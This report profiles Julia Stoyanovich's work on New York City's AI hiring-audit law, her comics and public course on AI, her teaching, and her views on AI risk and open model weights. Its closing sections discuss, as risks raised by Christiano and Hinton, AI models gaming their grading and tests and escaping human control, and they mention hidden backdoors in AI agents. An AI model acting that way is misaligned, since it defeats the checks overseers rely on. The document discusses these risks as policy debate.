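### What an audit done in advance can miss

Manish Raghavan, then a researcher at Cornell University, supported the bill but doubted that any audit could establish much about a tool before an employer uses it. He asked the council to require tests for differential validity, which occurs when a tool judges one group more accurately than another (Raghavan, 2020, *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology*).

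Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply for a job, and 40 in each group would do it well. A hiring tool selects 40 from each group, so the impact ratio is 1. Among the White applicants it finds 36 of the 40 strong candidates, but among the Black applicants it does no better than chance and finds 16. A strong White candidate then has a 90% chance of selection and a strong Black candidate 40%. The impact ratio does not reveal this difference, and neither would a test of whether the tool works overall, because 52 of the 80 people selected are strong, compared with an expected 32 from a lottery. So the audits of validity that Stoyanovich asked for would need to report results by group.

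Raghavan also pointed out that auditors can't measure disparities in attributes that applicants don't disclose, such as disability or sexual orientation, and that it isn't always desirable for vendors to collect such data. Stoyanovich had made a similar point about disability in her 2020 testimony. Her request on disability is therefore harder to meet than her request on age. An auditor could test for age bias by changing the graduation year on otherwise identical résumés, much as her team changed file formats, but many disabilities don't show up on a résumé.

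### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audit reports and notices. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Among the 267 of those employers with job openings in the city at the time, it found 14 reports and 12 notices.

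These numbers are low, but they don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have sent its notice by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs.

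In the published audits, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But employers choose whether to publish, and a poor ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination. The researchers calculated that the largest fine for a full year of violations is about $547,500, and a lawsuit could cost far more. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and auditors left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

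*Auditing Work* helps to explain these results through interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, conducted between July and December 2023. Some blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. Auditors had trouble getting data from vendors, and some inferred race or sex from names, although the city forbids it. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Several audit firms reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

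The study covers only the law's first months, and some of its authors had commented on the draft rules, so they were not neutral observers. The study also recorded benefits. One auditor said the audits had made clients think about responsible AI, and another compared the law to a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the rest.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State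 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of auditors, the data they used and the posting of results. Nobody has ruled on these. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so they had made some effort to comply, and neither review covered employers that had published none.

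The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better and consult the city's technology office. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. That refusal is hard to defend, because a candidate who never receives a notice has no easy way of knowing there is anything to complain about.

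### What better enforcement would not fix

Without amending the law, the city could repair the hotline, review audits properly and look for employers that ignore the law's requirements. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, poor enforcement explains much of the silence since 2023.

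Perfect enforcement would still leave most of the gaps that Stoyanovich had named. Every covered employer could publish a flawless audit of a tool that selects people at random or turns away older applicants, and rejected candidates would still get no explanation. The narrow definition is probably the most damaging design flaw, because it determines which employers have any duties. Her four recommendations in January 2023 did not include changing it, but Brown, Brooks-Powers and others pressed the point, and later evidence has supported them. Even the notices she wanted would reach only candidates whose employers accept that the law applies to them.

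New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees, but it does not amend Local Law 144. In an August legal summary, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe the same duties of audit, publication and notice.

Other states have adapted the idea. Cunningham and Witt trace Connecticut's new law, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027, partly to New York's. Connecticut's law requires no bias audits, but employers will have to tell people what a tool is for, what kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. These disclosures are close to Stoyanovich's posting label. An earlier version of the bill would also have made employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision, much like her decision label, but legislators removed that requirement.

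## What does she teach the public about AI, and which AI risks does she stress?

Stoyanovich complained that vendors and employers dominated the debate over New York City's hiring law while job seekers hardly took part. She thinks the public should help decide how AI is used, and much of her teaching aims to prepare people to do so. She discussed this in October 2025 on an education podcast, Lesser's *Greedy Algorithms, Public Goods* (2025). An NYU Tandon notice, also titled *Greedy Algorithms, Public Goods*, quotes her as saying that even smart and well-meaning people cannot take it upon themselves to decide how these systems should operate: "That's not our choice. It's everybody's." NYU Tandon's *Far more than just a tool* quotes another article, in which she called for guardrails that are "both legal and lived".

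She has come to see technology as the easier part of the problem. In an interview for Government Technology's *Comic Book Bridges Gap Around Education in AI, Ethics*, she called the lack of education in responsible AI "perhaps the greatest impediment to progress in this field". She made comics because she thought that the conversation had been far too serious and that people have to feel a topic is within reach before they can learn about it.

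### What the comics teach

Stoyanovich makes the comics with Falaah Arif Khan, a computer scientist and artist. The "Data, Responsibly" series is mainly for readers who already know something about data science, and "We are AI" is for the general public.

The first "Data, Responsibly" volume, Arif Khan and Stoyanovich's *Mirror, Mirror* (2020), asks which research gets funding, whom researchers build models for, and which problems they try to solve. One of its main subjects is technology that shuts out disabled people. Khan and Stoyanovich chose a typeface designed for dyslexic readers and wrote descriptions of the pictures for blind readers, but screen-reading software read the first version in the wrong order, and they needed several rounds of advice from Chancey Fleet to fix it. Stoyanovich told *Government Technology* that people with good intentions still lack the training and tools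 to make their work accessible.

The second volume, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich's *Fairness and Friends* (2021), is a guide to political philosophy for computer scientists. It teaches that "equal opportunity" has several meanings and gives each a short caption.

An invented example shows how they differ. A firm has one trainee job, and four people take its test. Amy scores 90 after months of private tutoring. Ben is as talented and hardworking as Amy, but he can't afford a tutor and scores 84. Carla has less natural talent and no tutor, but she works the hardest and scores 78. Dan, the owner's nephew, scores 60.

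| View | Caption in the comic | What it implies here |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | "You do you!" | The firm may hire anyone it likes, including Dan |
| Formal | "Careers open to talents" | Amy gets the job because she scored highest |
| Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls | "Equally talented babies must be given equal life prospects" | Amy and Ben should have had the same chance, since only tutoring separates them |
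| Luck-egalitarian | "Nothing that you did not choose for yourself should affect your life prospects" | Carla has the strongest claim, if effort is the only thing the applicants chose |

An engineer who sorts applicants by score has adopted the formal view, perhaps without noticing. The test scores can't show whether that was the right choice. Under the last two views, what happened before the test also matters, so adjusting scores is only one possible remedy. The firm or the city could pay for Ben's tutoring instead.

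### A course that needs no expert

"We are AI" is also a course, which Stoyanovich's center developed in 2021 with Queens Public Library and P2PU, a non-profit that promotes open education. The paper *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes the course's format, the learning circle, in which a small group of volunteers studies together without a teacher. A facilitator organises the meetings and leads the discussion from prepared materials, but needn't know much about AI. Each of the five 90-minute sessions has its own volume of the comic, and none requires mathematics, programming or homework.

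In the first session, everyone writes down a recipe for chicken noodle soup, and the group discusses whose is best. A recipe is an algorithm, a series of steps for getting a result. The group finds that no recipe is best for everyone, since a parent may care about nutrition and a café owner about ease of preparation. So before they look at any software, learners see that someone has to choose an algorithm's goal. In a later session, they try a simulation of discriminatory hiring at a fictional company called Stock Mart and look for pre-existing, technical and emergent bias in it. In the last session, they discuss a fictional child protection department that uses software to estimate which children are at risk of injury or death.

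The published results come from two groups of librarians and other staff at NYU, who rated their own understanding of AI from 1 to 10.

| | New York, summer 2023 | Abu Dhabi, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 26 |
| Completed both surveys | 12 | 18 |
| Average rating before the course | 4.08 | 4.19 |
| Average rating afterwards | 6.33 | 5.89 |

These gains are encouraging, but they reflect confidence as much as knowledge. Someone who enjoyed the sessions might feel better informed but still be unable to spot a faulty hiring tool. The study had no comparison group, and about a quarter of the participants didn't complete both surveys. Most of those who answered still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. University staff who volunteer for a course also aren't typical of the public. Two small groups of library patrons in Queens took an early version,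 but the paper gives no scores for them.

There is better evidence that the course can spread without its creators, since two librarians from the summer group led the autumn one. It is harder to tell whether it gives people any control over AI. Participants asked for "concrete" things they could do, and the team proposed a new module on how ordinary citizens can get involved. But education alone can't change how AI developers involve the public. Stoyanovich and colleagues acknowledge that developers who invite people to take part tend to consult them marginally and keep the decisions to themselves.

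### What she teaches data scientists

Stoyanovich first taught her university course in responsible data science in spring 2019. According to *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (Stoyanovich and Lewis, 2019), technical students often regard ethics courses as a distraction from the "real" material because those courses rely on reading and involve no programming. Her course combines reading with programming. Its six modules cover recent controversies, the data lifecycle, fairness, transparency, privacy, and law and professional ethics. Machine learning is not a prerequisite, partly so that students meet these questions early.

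In the first lab, students reproduce part of *Machine Bias*, the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation into software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The first module also previews mathematical results showing that a system generally can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Stoyanovich and Lewis teach these results early to dispel any belief that technology alone can solve the problem.

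For example, suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, but only 20 of the 100 in group B. The software finds 80% of the people who will reoffend in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. By these two measures, it seems to treat the groups alike.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
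| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who won't reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A person in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. In general,

false alarm rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *h*,

where *p* is the share of the group who will reoffend, *v* is the share of flagged people who do, and *h* is the share of reoffenders the software finds. If *v* and *h* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the software makes no false alarms at all. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

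For the final project, pairs of students spend about four weeks making a nutritional label for an automated decision system that somebody else built. They examine how its data were collected and cleaned, compare its accuracy across groups, and say whether they would be comfortable deploying it.

Students praised the course, and several asked for more on transparency. One wrote that choosing between the mean and the median when setting an insurance rate is an ethical decision. Stoyanovich and Lewis also judged the projects insightful. This suggests technical students will take ethics seriously when it involves technical work, but it doesn't show whether they later build fairer systems.

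### The risks she stresses

Stoyanovich set out her views on AI risk most directly in a January 2024 podcast interview with Deighan and Diesinger (2024), *The Path to Responsible AI with Julia Stoyanovich of NYU*. She objected to the story that AI "is about to take over" and has a mind of its own. She thinks this story lets the people who profit from AI blame the technology for the harm it does. To her, "responsible AI" means that people are responsible, and she thinks chatbots designed to sound human make that responsibility easier to forget.

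Most of the risks she named already existed. People follow a tool's advice without asking whether it is right, so some decisions are biased and others are arbitrary. Companies use personal data in ways that people can't control. She also mentioned the low pay of workers who help build AI, its environmental harm, and autonomous weapons, which she called a "very, very scary" use of the technology. She worried that excitement about generative AI would distract governments from the simpler software that already affects jobs, loans and housing.

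She proposed four questions to ask before using an AI system:

- Does it meet a clear need?
- Can current data, software and hardware solve the problem?
- Can anyone check that the solution works?
- Are the people who will use it ready to challenge its advice?

Her example of a system that passes is fast MRI, in which AI fills in the gaps in a quick medical scan. Doctors can compare the results with ordinary scans, and they know they remain responsible for the diagnosis. In her view, tools that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé fail because there is no way to check their answers.

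By this standard she considered the release of ChatGPT "extremely irresponsible". She even thought researchers shouldn't study such systems, because the companies that make them should pay to work out how to control them. But she later used ChatGPT to help with the style of her 2025 congressional testimony, as she disclosed in a note there.

Stoyanovich gave that testimony to a US House subcommittee on April 8, 2025, at a hearing about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models had performed about as well as leading American ones at a lower cost. In *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, Stoyanovich (2025) explained that such models predict likely sequences of words and "do not possess consciousness or true comprehension". She concentrated on privacy and national security. DeepSeek's assistant stored users' chats on servers in China. If many American engineers used it, their questions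 could reveal how their companies' systems worked, and officials who used it to draft memos could reveal a negotiating strategy.

This danger comes more from the hosted service than from the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers doesn't have to send its chats to China. But it still can't tell everything the model was trained on, because DeepSeek described its training data in general terms without naming all the sources. Stoyanovich asked Congress to fund open research, encourage disclosure and pass strong data protection rules.

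At a UN panel on young people and AI in February 2026, she also warned that human accountability begins to dissolve when AI does too much of the "doing", according to NYU Tandon. She told a story she had co-written, *Happy Birthd-AI*, about a boy who lets an AI system take over his plans for his mother's birthday, gets a hollow result, and eventually learns to work with the AI. A children's story is not evidence that AI weakens accountability, but the concern fits her fourth question. A doctor who rarely reads a scan without help may lose the skill needed to challenge the software while remaining responsible for the diagnosis.

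### What she has and hasn't said about losing control of AI

In the 2024 interview, one of the hosts called the existential risk from AI overhyped and asked about more pressing risks. She answered without saying whether she agreed with him. The other host mentioned attempts to pause AI development, and she didn't take up the point. She dislikes the takeover story, but she does not appear to have said publicly how likely she thinks human extinction is, whether she supported the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, or what she thinks about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

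Stoyanovich said she was "not a fan of the term alignment", which usually means making AI systems act as people intend. She thinks the term suggests that engineers can automate moral judgement, which she considers impossible and undesirable. One host asked about AI that writes its own code and might one day improve itself. She replied, "I don't believe that that's the case", though it isn't clear which part she meant. If she doubted that AI could write code, she has since been proved wrong, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

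Others think loss of control should come first. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, worries that training rewards models for what is easy to measure rather than for helping people. He fears that models may therefore learn to exploit flaws in how they are graded and eventually escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

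This argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or to understand anything in Stoyanovich's sense, because a model that learned to cheat on its tests could be dangerous either way. It also doesn't excuse the companies, because if a training method teaches models to cheat, the people who chose that method are responsible. Her objection is therefore a good answer to anyone who blames AI for a company's decisions, but it doesn't show that an AI takeover is unlikely.

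Stoyanovich and Hinton disagree about whether people can keep control of AI by choosing to. Stoyanovich said in 2024 that "we are in control here", and she wants institutions and professionals to use that control. Hinton warns that good intentions may not be enough, because nobody has the technical means to keep control. She can point to harms that are happening now, while the case for putting AI takeover first depends on a forecast. But if the forecast is right, waiting for comparable evidence would be very dangerous, because people might not be able to take control back.

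A model that can game its tests would fail the third of Stoyanovich's four questions, because nobody could reliably check that it works. That would be a good reason not to release it, though she has not applied these questions to superintelligence.

### Should companies publish their models?

Stoyanovich's support for open models is harder to reconcile with these concerns. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. She told Congress that open models speed up research, train more experts, help outsiders find security flaws, let small firms compete and give a country influence over global standards. She also warned that weights reveal little about why a model gives a particular answer, so developers should disclose their training data and test results too.

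The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them afterward. A company that finds a dangerous use of a hosted model can block users or change the model, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Her testimony doesn't discuss this problem.

The more a model can do, the more this matters. Suppose a developer publishes a model and then learns that it is good at breaking into computer networks. Criminals can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they are doing. The developer could have tested the model and removed material about cyberattacks from its training data before release, but if those precautions missed something, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

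According to Stoyanovich, DeepSeek's open models performed about as well as the leading American models, most of which were closed. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could therefore appear later in one that anyone can download.

Defenders can also use open models to find and fix flaws, and criminals can misuse closed models too. Holding back American models wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs, which supports her point about competition. These are good arguments for publishing most models, but weak ones for publishing a model that can break into well-protected networks, because attackers could use it before defenders had fixed the flaws it finds.

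Most of what she asked for doesn't depend on publishing such a model. She wanted the government to encourage companies to release weights, but her written list of required disclosures for federally funded projects covers the model's design, training and test results. A developer could publish all of these and keep dangerous weights private. That would be a sensible limit on her proposal, though independent researchers would then need another way to examine the model.

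### Where the two agendas meet

Outside evaluation is one such way, and people who worry about AI takeover have as much reason to want it as Stoyanovich does. She warned Congress that a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data. Christiano worries that models learn to game their grading. Either problem can make a high score misleading, so it makes sense to have outsiders design new tests and to require developers to disclose how they trained and tested the model. Stoyanovich asked for public benchmarks and safety audits, and ADM+S Centre's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI* (2025) adds "reproducibility audits". A developer can let outsiders test a closed model without publishing its weights if it gives them enough access.

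The two sides would still spend their time and money differently. TechTarget reported that at the same 2025 hearing, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Congress to put AI security first because AI agents can contain hidden backdoors, while Stoyanovich called for more research on data governance. An evaluation has to cover both kinds of problem. The same model could be able to break into a company's network and also score a résumé differently when it is submitted as a PDF, and neither a bias audit nor a hacking test would detect both.
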